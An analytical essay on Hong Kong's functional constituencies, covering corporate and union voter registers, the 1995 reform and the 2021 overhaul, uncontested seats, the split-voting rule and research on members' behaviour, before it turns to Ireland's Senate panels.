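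The three Kwok brothers, who controlled the developer Sun Hung Kai Properties, had stakes in 11 of the 191, including a car park operator, a toll road and a driving school. A stake does not always bring control of the vote, and the developer owned more than half of only three of these companies. It owned exactly half of another three, 43 per cent of one and 30 per cent of another. The other three belonged wholly or mostly to the Kowloon Motor Bus group, in which the developer held 33 per cent.

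Other tycoons had similar holdings, often in the same firms. Li Ka-shing's Hutchison Whampoa and the Kwoks' company each owned 43 per cent of a river cargo terminal. If each firm is counted once, Webb's lists give ten business groups stakes in 39 of the 191 electors, though he was unsure about one of them.

The Hong Kong government controlled three electors (the Airport Authority and two railway companies), so the executive could help elect a member of the legislature that was supposed to check it. Companies owned by the governments of Singapore, Dubai and mainland China also had stakes in electors.

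Trade associations held many more votes than any tycoon. Webb counted 36 for taxis, 19 for minibuses and 10 for driving instructors, together just over a third of the 191. Their names suggest that they shared members. Separate taxi associations covered all of the New Territories, its northern district, its north-west and Sai Kung, a town in its east. An owner could presumably join several.

Webb thought the rules encouraged transport bodies to multiply, because each had one vote whatever its size. Two bus companies with a common owner would lose a vote by merging, and an association that split in two would gain one. The number of registered transport electors rose from 137 in 1998 to 152 in 2000 and 182 in 2004, and Webb doubted that the number of people in the industry had grown nearly as fast. The government added new names to the list by bill, so sitting legislators voted on who would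 elect one of their colleagues.

This is good evidence that there was an incentive to game the register, but weaker evidence that anyone did. Webb did not investigate who belonged to the associations, and he accepted that some might be separate for historical reasons. Some of the growth may have come from older firms that had been left off the list. No one had a majority either. Even if all 65 associations had registered and voted together, they would have needed another 27 of the 182 votes to be sure of the seat. But the study shows that 191 names stood for far fewer independent interests, as Weber had predicted would happen with occupational lists.

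The real estate constituency is a similar example. In December 1998 the Hong Kong Human Rights Monitor, a campaign group, published an analysis which found that Robert Ng, the chairman of the developer Sino Group, and companies he controlled held roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the constituency's votes. The group compared this to the voting power of 15,940 people in a geographical constituency. The percentage is more reliable, because the comparison depends on how one equates a seat elected by firms with one elected by residents.

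*Getting to 601*, a later article by Webb (Webb-site, 2020), explains how a developer can get so many votes. Developers typically put each large project into its own company, and each company can have a vote. Conglomerates also enrol many subsidiaries in the chambers of commerce. Some of the same owners would therefore appear in several constituencies.

One vote per firm does not always favour the largest firms, however. In Financial Services, which is mainly for stockbrokers, the biggest 65 firms handled 92 per cent of the stock exchange's turnover in early 2020, but each of the exchange's 704 participants had one vote. Webb called it the small brokers' constituency. Neither fund managers nor the tens of thousands of people licensed to work in the industry had votes there.

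### What the secrecy of the registers hides

Webb could study the transport constituency because the law listed its eligible voters by name. He could not publish the names of the nine that had not registered. Anyone could inspect the register at a government office after signing a declaration, but could not copy it or use it for purposes unrelated to an election. Loh reports a penalty of up to six months in prison for reproducing it. No court had settled whether research counted as a permitted purpose.

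The usual defence of such rules is privacy, which makes sense for 85,000 teachers but much less sense for a bank or bus company that helps to choose a legislator. Loh also rejects the argument that secrecy prevents bribery, because the rules applied equally to elections that were already over.

Outsiders can read the rule that members of the chambers of commerce qualify to vote, but they cannot freely publish a list of which members have registered. This makes it hard to repeat Webb's work on other sectors and find out, say, how many votes one developer has across real estate, tourism and the commercial seats. The register does not distinguish corporate voters with thousands of staff from those that may have only the owner of a shelf company behind them.

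A company appoints a person to vote, but even a complete published register would not show whether the board, the chairman or a parent company abroad decided how. Loh points out that candidates often cannot know this either, or check that the person voted as the company wished. Simon Young and Anthony Law, two legal scholars who wrote a chapter of the book, found that many of the steps in deciding who qualifies were not in the law. Officials or private associations settled them case by case.

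Mistakes in the register are also hard to find. Apple Daily's *Now-defunct restaurants remain as voters for Hong Kong legislative election* (2020) identified two branches of the Yoshinoya fast-food chain that were still on the provisional catering register after they had closed and lost their licences, which had belonged to different companies within the chain. Two outdated entries would not swing an electorate of 8,018, and the newspaper found no evidence that anyone had voted with them.

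### The broad franchise of 1995 and its reversal

Hong Kong has changed its voter lists often enough to allow some comparisons of who wins under different lists, which cannot be done with a register from a single date. However, something else always changed at the same time.

The largest expansion came under Chris Patten, the last British governor. For the 1995 election he added nine functional constituencies that together covered the rest of the working population. An insurance clerk, for example, could vote in a constituency for finance, insurance, real estate and business services. Employees qualified through their employer's main line of business and the self-employed through their own. The government also ended corporate voting in the older constituencies. More than 1.1 million people could vote in 1995, about eight times as many as in 1998.

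Beijing considered the reform a breach of its understanding with Britain. On the day of the 1997 handover, it replaced the elected Council with a provisional one, which restored corporate voting and cut the electorate to fewer than 140,000 for the 1998 election.

Insurance gives a fairly close comparison. In 1995 Andrew Cheng of the Democratic Party won the broad constituency that included insurance workers. In 1998 insurance companies were the voters for the new Insurance seat, and Bernard Chan, an insurance executive, won it. Textiles had its own seat in both elections. Leung Yiu-chung, a left-wing democrat and labour activist, won it in 1995, when textile workers voted. Sophie Leung, a businesswoman from the pro-business Liberal Party, won it in 1998, when companies were the main voters. The Import and Export seat also moved from a pro-democracy member to a pro-Beijing one.

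Some seats can serve as controls. The banker David Li held the old Finance seat before and after both changes. Patten's reform had ended corporate voting for that seat, but it put ordinary bank staff in one of the new constituencies instead of letting them vote in Finance. Education and Legal, where professionals voted as individuals throughout, kept the same pro-democracy members in 1995 and 1998. Pro-democracy candidates also won most of the directly elected seats in both years, so a general swing towards Beijing cannot explain the results.

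The comparison still has faults. Insurance was a small part of the 1995 constituency, and property agents and office staff may have provided most of Cheng's votes. Sovereignty had changed, the Council had just spent a year without elected members, and the voting system for geographical seats was new. Some 1995 constituencies had disappeared, including Manufacturing, which the union leader Lee Cheuk-yan had won. But the seats that changed hands were the ones whose voters had changed, which is hard to explain another way.

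The episode also shows that corporate votes can be replaced with individual ones, as the government did in 1995. Yet in 2005 officials were still replying to critics that few people had offered concrete ways of doing this. Webb suggested in 2020 that the government could do it again by using the annual returns in which employers name their staff to the tax authorities.

### Functional seats with three million voters

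The next expansion, in 2012, kept the corporate electorates and added new seats. A plan the Council rejected in 2005 would have given more seats to Hong Kong's district councils, local bodies with little power. Only district councillors would have voted for these seats, and the chief executive, who heads the city's government, appointed 102 of the 529 councillors.

The version that passed in 2010 was a compromise with the Democratic Party. District councillors would nominate candidates for five new seats from among themselves, but everyone without a vote in another functional constituency could vote for them. The seats, called District Council (Second), had an electorate of more than three million people. They were functional in name because candidates had to be district councillors, but otherwise they worked like a city-wide general election with proportional representation.

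Pro-democracy candidates won three of the five seats in 2012 and again in 2016. They also won eight other functional seats in 2016, all in professional or technical fields where individuals made up all or nearly all of the electorate, but no seats with a mainly corporate electorate. Asia Times listed the eight as education, information technology, health services, accountancy, social welfare, medicine, law, and architecture and planning.

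The five new functional seats did not change the existing ones. Finance still had only 125 voters in 2016, according to the Electoral Affairs Commission. The change also added five geographical seats. Together, the ten new seats took the Council from 60 members to 70 and kept its functional and geographical halves equal.

### New unions and new firms in 2019 and 2020

Opposition supporters had usually criticised functional elections and, in many constituencies, stayed out of them. That changed after the protests of 2019, which began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. They then set out to win 36 of the 70 seats in the Legislative Council election due in September 2020, which would require winning some functional seats they had never held.

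The Labour constituency was vulnerable because small unions had the same voting power as large ones. According to Webb, Hong Kong had 846 employee unions at the end of 2018, of which 525 had 250 members or fewer. These 525 unions contained 4.3 per cent of all union members but accounted for 62 per cent of the potential votes. The tea-leaf workers' union had 12 members. Webb thought it likely that some unions existed mainly for the vote, and observed that all three Labour legislators since 1997 had been pro-Beijing. In January 2020 he suggested that democrats could register hundreds of seven-member unions, but warned that Beijing's supporters would probably respond by registering more of their own.

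By then people were already forming unions in large numbers, though often for other reasons. The Japan Times (2020) reported in January that about 40 pro-democracy unions had formed or were registering. Their organisers talked about strikes and protecting staff whose employers had punished them for their opinions. Several hoped to work towards a mass strike for universal suffrage, and none of those quoted mentioned the Labour seats.

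Other organisers did want votes. The Standard's *Profusion of unions to reshape political landscape* reported an investigation by the public broadcaster RTHK, which found that at least 26 unions formed over three months had ties to the pro-democracy camp. Eighteen of them had applied from the address of the camp's main union federation. Thirteen other unions had possible ties to the government's side. A group that had helped 30 to 40 sets of people apply told RTHK that it wanted a more representative Election Committee. Unions elected 60 of the committee's 1,200 members, who chose the chief executive.

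Applications then rose sharply. Labour Solidarity gives an official figure of 4,386 between November 2019 and May 2020, compared with an average of 15 over the five preceding years. The labour minister said officials had received 4,289 during 2020 and still had to process about 80 per cent of them, Natalie Wong reported in the South China Morning Post.

Officials registered 491 new employee unions in 2020, which raised the total from 866 to 1,355, according to the Labour Department's *Annual Statistical Report of Trade Unions in Hong Kong 2020* (2021). Total membership fell by about 15,000 in the same year. At the end of the year, 726 unions, more than half of all employee unions, had 50 members or fewer, and together they had 1 per cent of the members.

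In the department's lists from farming to electrical equipment, 20 of the 24 unions registered in 2020 declared seven members, the legal minimum. One was the Hong Kong Gold Mining Labour Union, though the city has almost no gold industry. Another was for clerical and secretarial staff of petroleum companies. Some may have been real unions that had just started recruiting, but so many with exactly seven members suggests that the aim was registration itself.

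The lists do not show which camp had this aim. Most of these tiny unions had no declared link to a federation, and RTHK's count covers only a few dozen, so it would be wrong to attribute all 491 to either the opposition or the government's supporters. The evidence supports only the conclusion that both camps formed unions and that at least some on the opposition side did so to gain votes.

In 2021 the three Labour winners received 398, 373 and 371 votes, according to the Hong Kong Government Gazette's *Notice of Result of Election* (2021). Each union could vote for three candidates. By a rough calculation, if those votes had stayed the same, 399 additional unions acting together could have taken all three seats. At seven members each, those unions would have needed only 2,793 people, at a time when Hong Kong had more than 900,000 union members.

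None of this helped the opposition in 2020, because a union had to operate for a year before it could register to vote. The Labour register had 712 entries that summer, only 44 more than in 2016. The organisers concentrated on the Election Committee vote due in late 2021 partly because they knew about this rule.

There is much less evidence about company votes. Au Nok-hin, a democrat who had lost the Wholesale and Retail seat in 2016 by 1,231 votes to 2,290, urged eligible supporters to register in functional constituencies before the April deadline. He admitted that new companies would not meet the same one-year rule, but thought they were worth setting up for the Election Committee. There is no reliable count of how many people followed his advice.

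A register could also grow without padding, when people who were already eligible signed up. A restaurant owner who did so was exercising a right, and pro-Beijing politicians also urged their own supporters to register. Between 2016 and 2020, the register for engineers grew from 9,406 to 10,647 and the one for architects and planners from 7,371 to 9,096, but these voters needed professional qualifications.

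Some corporate electorates were too small and too close to Beijing for any such campaign. In 2020, would-be opposition candidates in real estate, financial services, insurance and tourism struggled to find the ten nominators they each needed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong elections*. Voters in those industries depended on mainland business and were under pressure to back pro-Beijing candidates.

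### The overhaul of 2021

In July 2020 the government postponed the election for a year, citing the pandemic. Many unions registered in the first half of 2020 would have completed their year of operation in time, but in March 2021 Beijing changed the rules. Under the new law, a union must have operated for three years before it applies to vote, according to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *劳工界*, a notice on the Labour constituency. Unions registered in 2020 therefore could not vote in 2021.

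The overhaul also changed the voter registers. The 2020 figures come from the Electoral Affairs Commission's *傳統功能界別選民的分項數字*, a breakdown of electors in the traditional functional constituencies.

| Constituency | Voters in 2020 | Voters in 2021 | Voters in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology (from 2021, Technology and Innovation) | 13,000 | 73 | 71 |
| Catering | 8,018 | 141 | 136 |
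| Wholesale and Retail | 6,104 | 2,015 | 1,804 |
| Sports, Performing Arts, Culture and Publication | 4,268 | 257 | 259 |
| Textiles and Garment | 1,607 | 348 | 350 |
| Import and Export | 1,603 | 231 | 332 |
| Tourism | 1,486 | 192 | 176 |
| Labour | 712 | 697 | 937 |
| Transport | 191 | 223 | 217 |
| Insurance | 134 | 126 | 120 |
| Finance | 121 | 114 | 112 |
| Education | 85,698 | 85,117 | 74,987 |

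In 2020, eight constituencies had both corporate and individual voters. The overhaul removed all 24,263 individuals from them. It also cut the number of corporate voters by more than half, from 18,200 to 8,579, even though the government added a new corporate constituency for mainland firms.

Fewer catering companies can now vote, because a restaurant company needs both a food licence and a vote on the board of one of three trade associations. Ordinary members of the associations no longer qualify. Tourism has a similar rule for travel agents. The right to vote has in effect moved from an association's members to the people who run it, which is the reverse of Cole's idea that members should supervise their representative.

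The transport register grew while most corporate registers shrank. The current schedule names five China Merchants companies, five from the shipping group COSCO and seven from Chu Kong, which Webb had traced to the Guangdong provincial government. Fourteen of these 17 names come after number 193 on the list of 228, which suggests that legislators added them late, probably in 2021, when the register grew by 32. State-owned sister companies thus gained votes as Webb had described for private conglomerates, except that legislators added their names to the schedule.

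In early 2020 the political scientist Ivan Choy named four functional constituencies as the opposition's best new targets: catering, engineering, wholesale and retail, and sport and culture. The overhaul cut the electorate by 98 per cent in catering, 67 per cent in wholesale and retail, and 94 per cent in sport and culture. Engineering, whose voters are individual professionals, stayed at about 10,700. The overhaul also cut the electorates for tourism and textiles, which Choy had not mentioned, so the cuts seem to have been driven more by a general wish for smaller and more predictable electorates than by particular threats.

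The results of the 2021 election need careful interpretation because much else also changed. The Council grew to 90 members, of whom the Election Committee chose 40, and the geographical seats fell from 35 to 20. A committee vetted every candidate. Many leading democrats were in custody, were abroad or refused to take part.

Comparing sectors helps to separate these causes. In Finance and Insurance, the registers barely changed, and the same two members, Chan Chun-ying and Chan Kin-por, won in both 2016 and 2021. Technology and Innovation lost nearly all its voters, and a pro-Beijing businessman replaced the democrat who had held the old seat. Education kept almost all its voters, but a member acceptable to Beijing replaced a democrat there too. Vetting and abstention, rather than the new register, must explain that result, and they probably explain part of the change in Technology and Innovation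 as well.

The Standard's *Highs and lows mark functional constituencies races* reported turnout of about 28 to 32 per cent in education, law, accountancy, and medicine and health, and 99 per cent in the new constituency for mainland firms. Social workers had the lowest turnout, 18 per cent, yet they elected Tik Chi-yuen, the only winner in any constituency from outside the pro-Beijing camp, with 1,400 votes, according to The Standard's *Meet the newbies in Hong Kong's legislature*. A large individual electorate could still elect someone unexpected, but only if the vetting committee let a suitable candidate stand.

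Unions formed in 2020 passed the three-year mark in 2023, and by 2025 the Labour electorate had grown by a third, from 697 to 937. Few of the new voters are likely to have been allies of the opposition, whose main union federation voted to disband in 2021. About 120 unions have dissolved or lost their registration since that year, according to the Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *勞工處增職位專責國安及監控工會*, an article on official supervision of unions. Opposition supporters' attempt to gain votes by forming unions may therefore have added votes to the other side.

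## How Hong Kong's functional members were elected and behaved in office

### Seats that nobody contested

Many of the voters on these registers never cast a ballot because only one candidate stood in their constituency. According to Loh, 11 of the 30 functional seats were uncontested in 2004. The number was 14 in 2008, according to a government notice, *LegCo election nomination gazetted* (2008), and 16 of 35 in 2012. The South China Morning Post's *2016 Legislative Council election* (2016) counted contests for only 58 of the Council's 70 seats that year, leaving 12 functional seats uncontested.

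*Functional constituency members in Hong Kong's Legislative Council* (Cheung, Ho and colleagues, 2015), a master's project at the University of Hong Kong, counts uncontested seats over the longest period. It found that at least 30 per cent of functional seats were uncontested at each of the nine elections from 1985 to 2012. Commercial (Second), the seat of the Chinese General Chamber of Commerce, was uncontested at all nine.

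The Finance constituency had one contested election. In 2000 David Li, the chairman of the Bank of East Asia, who had held the seat since 1985, beat Kung Lin-cheng by 89 votes to 32. Li then held the seat unopposed until he retired in 2012, and the next two members were also elected unopposed. The students' figures are probably a little low, because their list of constituencies with repeated walkovers leaves out Catering, whose winners had no opponent in 2004, 2008 or 2012.

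Whether a seat was contested depended heavily on who its voters were. In 2012 all eight constituencies whose voters were individual professionals, such as teachers, lawyers and engineers, were contested, but nine of the 11 seats filled only by corporate voters were not. This is roughly what Olson's theory predicts for small electorates. Such electorates need not consist of rich owners. The trade unions' three Labour seats were also uncontested in both 2008 and 2012.

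An uncontested election may only mean that the member is popular. Cole might have added that an organised occupation can debate its choice of representative in its own meetings, long before nominations open. Outsiders could not tell whether the chambers of commerce did this, and without a contest their voters could not remove a sitting member on polling day.

### The election of December 2025

Every functional seat was contested at the most recent election. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *2025 Legislative Council General Election* lists 60 candidates for the 30 seats. Five stood for Labour's three seats, three for Social Welfare's one seat, and exactly two in each of the other 26 constituencies. The results don't show whether anyone arranged this, but open nominations would be unlikely to produce the same number of candidates in fishing, law and banking.

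Some contests were close. Agriculture and Fisheries was won by 82 votes to 79, and Chan Chun-ying held Finance by 42 to 33. Others were lopsided, such as Technology and Innovation, where the winner had 65 votes to 6. The winners in those three constituencies and Insurance received 237 votes in total, while the winner in Education received 13,759.

Accountants voted out their sitting member, Edmund Wong, and elected Webster Ng by 4,389 votes to 3,618. *Surprises and defeats in Hong Kong Legco election* (Cheng, Au and colleagues, 2025) named four sitting members who lost their seats, and only Wong was standing in a functional constituency.

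Turnout was 40.09 per cent in the functional constituencies and 31.90 per cent in the geographical ones, according to the Hong Kong government's *Legislative Council General Election provisional voter turnout*. Functional turnout had been 32.22 per cent in 2021 (China Daily, 2025). It varied widely between constituencies, from between 35 and 38 per cent in education, law, accountancy, and medicine and health to 100 per cent in Technology and Innovation and in Commercial (Third), the seat for mainland Chinese firms. All 307 voters in Commercial (Third) had voted by 12.30 pm, five hours after the polls opened, according to *Govt officials, biz leaders support LegCo election* (Chan, 2025). That suggests organised voting, although it is also easier for a company to send one employee to vote than for 74,000 teachers to find the time.

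### Split voting, step by step

From 1997 until the 2021 overhaul, functional members' collective power mattered more than any single seat. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, set two different tests for votes in the Council.

A bill, motion or amendment proposed by the government passed if more than half of all the members present voted for it. If a member proposed it, it needed the votes of more than half of the functional members present and more than half of the geographical members present. Abstaining while present had the same effect as voting no.

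Suppose all 60 members of the 2004 Council were present and one of them proposed an amendment to a bill. If all 30 geographical members and 15 of the functional members voted for it, it would have 45 votes to 15 and would still fail, because 15 is only half of 30. If the government proposed the same change, it would need just 31 votes, and 30 of them could come from the functional members. (Loh puts the number needed for a veto at 16, but a tie within one group is enough.)

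The rule also let 15 geographical members block an amendment from a business member. Functional members as a group could therefore block other members' proposals but not pass their own.

Members had few other ways to make law. They could not introduce bills about public spending, the political structure or the operation of government, and they needed the chief executive's written consent to introduce bills on government policy. Their main opportunity was to propose amendments to government bills, and split voting applied to those amendments.

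China Brief's *Functional Constituencies And Hong Kong's Legco Elections* (2004) reports that in the seven years after the handover the two groups clashed most over constitutional reform, the accountability of the executive and labour rights, and that functional members mostly resisted change. The 2021 overhaul kept the double count but put the functional and geographical members in one group and the Election Committee's 40 members in the other, so functional members no longer have a veto of their own.

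### Locating legislators from their votes

The most careful study of the old rule, *Legislative Rules in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* (Smyth, Bianco and Chan, 2019), examines how a government without a ruling party kept control of a chamber to which its opponents could freely win election.

The analysis began with recorded votes and a technique called optimal classification, which gives each legislator a position on a map. For each vote, the program draws a straight line to separate the ayes from the noes, and it adjusts the positions and lines to leave as few votes as possible on the wrong side. Members who usually vote together end up close to each other. One direction on the map corresponded to views on democracy and Beijing's control, and the other to views on economic issues such as welfare and regulation.

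They then worked out which policies each group could end up with if its members were free to keep proposing alternatives. Every possible policy is also a point on the map, and each member prefers the policies nearest to their own position. One policy beats another if a majority prefers it, and *covers* the other if it also beats everything the other beats. A covered policy is unlikely to be the final result, because its opponents can propose the policy that covers it. The policies that nothing covers make up the uncovered set, which the three researchers estimated by laying a fine grid over the map and comparing the points.

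In the Council elected in 2012, the uncovered sets of the geographical and functional members, meaning the policies that could be stable choices within each group, did not overlap. The geographical members' set was friendlier to democratic reform and social spending. No policy could therefore be a stable choice for both groups, as split voting required of a member's proposal. The uncovered set for the whole chamber, which mattered for government proposals, was very close to the positions of the DAB, the largest pro-Beijing party, whose views the researchers used as a stand-in for the government's.

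A reviewer of the paper objected that members might still agree on something between the two sets if they disliked existing policy enough. Smyth and colleagues replied that such a compromise could be amended further, that pro-government members could get a better deal from the government, and that the records showed no such compromise. The last reply is the strongest, because the uncovered set predicts where bargaining ends and does not rule out any particular vote.

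The researchers also tested their argument on 629 recorded votes from the first halves of the terms that began in 2008 and 2012. They left out voice votes, all of which passed, and the hundreds of amendments that a few members had tabled to delay bills. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a proposal changes its chance of passing. Adding up the coefficients that apply to a proposal gives a score *s*, and the chance of passing is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In one version of the model, a member's motion starts with a score of −0.32. A government proposal adds 4.2, an amendment to a government proposal subtracts 2.7, and an opposition proposer subtracts 0.57. These numbers give the following chances.

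| Type of proposal | Score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Government proposal | 3.88 | 98% |
| Motion by a member outside the opposition | −0.32 | 42% |
| Motion by an opposition member | −0.89 | 29% |
| Amendment to a government proposal, by a member outside the opposition | −3.02 | 5% |
| Amendment to a government proposal, by an opposition member | −3.59 | 3% |

The proposals with a fair chance of passing were motions, which had no legal effect. Only one government measure in the data failed, an amendment to a telecommunications bill.

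These results do not isolate the effect of split voting. The government's supporters held most of the functional seats and nearly half of the geographical ones, so they could have voted down most opposition amendments under a simple majority too. A better test would be to count the members' proposals that failed despite winning a majority of the whole chamber. Loh reports that many ordinary motions failed this way. The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain, because opposition members proposed nearly all the amendments to government bills, leaving few from other members with which to estimate the model.

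Smyth and colleagues also simulated a Council in which pro-government members won two more geographical seats, giving them an 18 to 17 majority in that group. The two uncovered sets then overlapped, and members could have passed amendments that the government did not want. They suggest this is one reason the authorities became interested in vetting candidates even as their allies were gaining seats.

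### What members did with their seats

Split voting explains what functional members could block. For Loh's book, the think tank Civic Exchange organised research into how these members chose to act.

Tony Latter, an economist and former deputy chief executive of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, examined the positions that members took in economic debates from 2000 to 2004. He summarised the results in a South China Morning Post article, *Narrow minds and values*. He found that the 30 functional members put the interests of their own constituencies first. Half of them belonged to a party, most often the pro-business Liberal Party, and these members put the party line second. Ten of the 30 sometimes made significant contributions that were independent of sector and party.

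Latter observes that the seats represented producers and hardly ever consumers. Teachers and doctors voted for the education and medical members, but pupils and patients did not. Labour members mostly spoke for people as employees. The Webbs had feared this arrangement, though they expected producers to quarrel with each other more than Hong Kong's did. Functional members asked for a border industrial zone, a logistics park, a design and fashion hub and help for small firms, and the other functional members tended to support each request or at least not oppose it. Taxpayers in general would bear the cost of each.

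Loh adds that Latter thought the functional seats might have encouraged the government to intervene more in the economy than Hong Kong traditionally had. That would count against Beijing's argument that the seats protected capitalism. But Latter was judging speeches, and a member's call for a logistics park doesn't show that the government built one. To show that the seats changed policy, a researcher would need to compare what members asked for with what the government later paid for.

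In a letter that Loh reprints, Raymond Ho, who represented the engineers, described this kind of work to them before the 2004 election. He said his efforts had led the government to commit HK$29 billion a year to infrastructure, about 10 per cent more than before, and mentioned a possible large demonstration if officials did not act faster. Candidates exaggerate their influence, so the letter is weak evidence that Ho won the money, but it is good evidence of what he thought engineers would reward. The engineers were individual professionals voting in a contested seat, which suggests that large electorates can also want favours.

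Rowena Kwok and Chow Chiu-tak studied functional members' work on social policy between 1998 and 2004. They counted the members' questions, motions, amendments, committee memberships, attendance and votes, and closely followed two pieces of legislation, a bill on school management and a safety regulation for people who work at computer screens. They describe a pattern of "role fixing", in which members worked hardest when their own sector had something at stake. Otherwise, those with a party voted with it, and functional members in general tended to support the government.

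That last habit matters because it gives the government a reserve of support on questions where those members' sectors have no stake.

Some members missed many votes. In 2010 the South China Morning Post's *Easy come* analysed the Council's voting records and found that four of the six members who missed the most votes were functional members who had won their seats unopposed in 2008, although only 14 of the 60 members had been elected that way. One of the four was David Li of the Finance constituency. Timothy Fok, who represented sport and culture, attended 61 per cent of meetings, while nearly everyone else attended at least 94 per cent. But poor voting records were not confined to safe seats. The League of Social Democrats, a radical opposition party whose members were directly elected, missed 39 per cent of votes in the same session.

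A bank chairman who seldom voted may have represented the banks poorly, or the banks may have wanted a member who would turn up for the votes that mattered to them. Attendance figures cannot show which, because they count a vote on bank regulation the same as a vote on an unrelated motion.

### The case for the functional seats

Officials defended the seats mainly as a source of "balanced participation", meaning that people from every walk of life would have some part in politics. This is hard to fit with Latter's findings that employers, professions and unions had seats, while pensioners, consumers and environmentalists had almost no voice through the functional system.

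A narrower version of the defence is more persuasive. Parties that speak for business do badly with the general public, and a legislature without them would lack a point of view that matters in a commercial city. The 2025 results support the first claim, as the Business and Professionals Alliance won eight seats, all functional or from the Election Committee, according to TVB's *Legco election's turnout rate exceeds 31 percent*. This is an argument for giving business some seats, but it does not justify giving business and the professions most of the seats in half the chamber, or a veto over everyone else's proposals.

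The argument that functional constituencies bring in expertise also has some support. Latter thought they had brought a few capable people into the Council who might not have won seats in a rowdier geographical campaign, and ten independent contributors out of 30 is not negligible. This does not settle whether experts need a vote or only a chance to advise.

The large professional constituencies provide the best evidence in favour of functional seats. Their elections were competitive, and they repeatedly elected members who opposed the government, including eight in 2016. In this respect they behaved much as Cole hoped organised occupations would. Their record also supports extending individual voting to the other constituencies.

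Functional voters were more in favour than geographical voters of electing the chief executive and the whole Council directly, although many people also supported special influence for the educated and well-off. DeGolyer's *Comparative profiles and attitudes of FC voters versus GC voters* compares 1,286 telephone interviews with registered functional voters from every constituency, held between May and September 2004, with 3,363 interviews of geographical voters. DeGolyer suggests that functional voters' greater involvement in civic life had shown them how divisive the system was.

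Functional voters favoured reform but elected members who mostly blocked it, probably in large part because of how votes were converted into seats. Most functional voters were professionals in a few big constituencies, so a survey that interviews voters in proportion to their numbers will mostly reflect their views. The small corporate electorates had far more seats per voter. Their views may also have been different, but a telephone survey is a poor way to find out how a company decides its vote.

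### The minimum wage, and who was in control

Two explanations fit much of this record. One is that business captured half the legislature and used it to protect itself. The other is that the government used business members to control the legislature. Both predict that functional members would block the opposition's proposals, so the thousands of votes in which they did so don't help distinguish between them. Cases in which business and the government wanted different things are more useful.

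Members argued about a minimum wage for more than a decade. Cheung and colleagues studied the motions, speeches and votes from 1999 to 2012 and concluded that the process took so long because members with opposing interests stayed loyal to their sectors and were reluctant to trade concessions. Supporters could do little while the government was unwilling to legislate. They could not introduce a bill without the chief executive's consent, and even a motion urging the government to act needed a majority of the functional members.

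In 2006 the government tried a voluntary minimum wage scheme for cleaners and security guards. Two years later it decided that the scheme had not worked, and it then introduced its own bill. Because it was a government bill, it needed only one overall majority, so employers' representatives could no longer veto it separately. The Council passed it in July 2010, and a minimum wage of HK$28 an hour took effect the following May.

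The long delay fits either account, but the ending fits government control better, because organised employers could hold off the law only as long as the government did not want it. Competition law followed a similar course. Loh describes how functional members opposed a general law against price-fixing and similar practices when officials preferred to deal with each industry separately. Officials later changed their minds, and the Council passed the government's competition bill in 2012.

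Beijing's 2021 overhaul removed more than half of the corporate voters, which also suggests that business was not in charge. If it had been, it should have been able to protect its own votes. Smyth and colleagues' finding that only one government measure failed seems to fit political control better than capture by business, too.

That finding has a weakness, because a government that expects to lose a vote will usually not hold one. Officials may have dropped or softened bills after private lobbying by developers or banks, and these bills would either be missing from the voting record or appear in it as government victories. To detect this influence, a researcher would need to compare the drafts that officials sent out for consultation, the replies from each sector and the final bills. Nobody has done this systematically for Hong Kong.

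Business leaders also helped choose the government that was supposed to control them. Industry, commerce and finance held a quarter of the places on the committee that chose the first chief executive in 1996, and the professions held another quarter.

The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture for the legislature as a whole. For years, functional members blocked proposals that most geographical members supported, but Beijing made the rule that let them do so, and the government gained at least as much from it as business did. There is better evidence of narrower influence by individual sectors, which used their seats to seek public money and resist particular regulations, as when the catering member opposed a smoking ban in restaurants. Other members seldom tried to stop them.

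### Why later votes show less

Since 2021, anyone who wants to stand for the Council has needed nominations from the Election Committee and approval from a Candidate Eligibility Review Committee. The Election Committee now has up to 1,500 members, and at least two nominations must come from each of its five sectors. According to the Electoral Affairs Commission's report on the 2025 election, the national security police review the candidates, and a separate national security committee gives an opinion on any who fail the loyalty requirement. The review committee accepted all 161 nominations in 2025, including the 60 functional ones. The vetting may still have had an effect, because people who expect a refusal are unlikely to apply.

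The South China Morning Post's *How did Hong Kong's first 'patriots-only' Legislative Council perform?* (2025) analysed the term from 2022 to 2025. Members passed 86 per cent of bills on a show of hands, compared with 62 per cent in the previous term, and held only 19 roll calls on government bills. Functional members asked an average of about 25 questions each, against 33 for geographical members. Tommy Cheung, the catering member, asked five and said it was simpler to approach officials directly. But Erik Yim, representing the mainland firms in Commercial (Third), asked 40, the joint highest total in the Council.

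These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Before 2021, functional members who voted with the government chose to do so in a chamber where others did not. Since then, agreement may only mean that people who disagree were never candidates. The geographical members are also no longer an independent guide to what the public wants. Much of the bargaining has moved to private meetings, which the chief executive, John Lee, made regular. With so few roll calls, a method like optimal classification would have very little data to use.

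Vetted members did not always obey the government. In September 2025 they voted down a government bill to recognise same-sex partnerships, the only bill to fail that term. Liberal Party members supported the fewest government bills, so some business members still had their own views. Neither is strong evidence for or against capture, because the partnerships bill had little to do with any sector's economic interests, and the few dissenting votes on other bills did not change the results.

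Tik Chi-yuen, the social workers' member from outside the pro-Beijing camp, never moved a motion. He told the newspaper that he had considered one on political reform, but that many people had raised concerns, including that it would be futile. He was not among the three candidates for the seat in 2025.

Hong Kong held elections for the Election Committee on 22 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Hong Kong announces results of 2026 Election Committee subsector elections* (2026), 856 candidates competed for 723 places, and another 259 people were returned unopposed. The new committee will serve from February 2027 to January 2032 and will nominate the candidates for any Council election in that time. The functional constituencies no longer had uncontested seats by 2025, but such seats were still common on the committee that decides who may stand in those constituencies.

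## Ireland's Senate panels: a case history from 1938 to 2025

Organisations can propose candidates for the vocational panels in Ireland's 1937 constitution but, unlike Hong Kong's corporate voters, they have no votes to multiply. Anyone who wanted to manipulate the system had to target the right to nominate or the politicians who vote.

### Catholic vocationalism and de Valera's compromise

In the 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo anno*, Pope Pius XI urged employers and workers in the same industry to organise together instead of confronting each other as classes. Irish Catholics who took up the idea called it vocationalism. In The Journal's *We may be about to abolish it*, the historian Martin O'Donoghue describes vocationalism as a variant of the corporate state, in which each sector of the economy would have a council with equal numbers of employers and workers.

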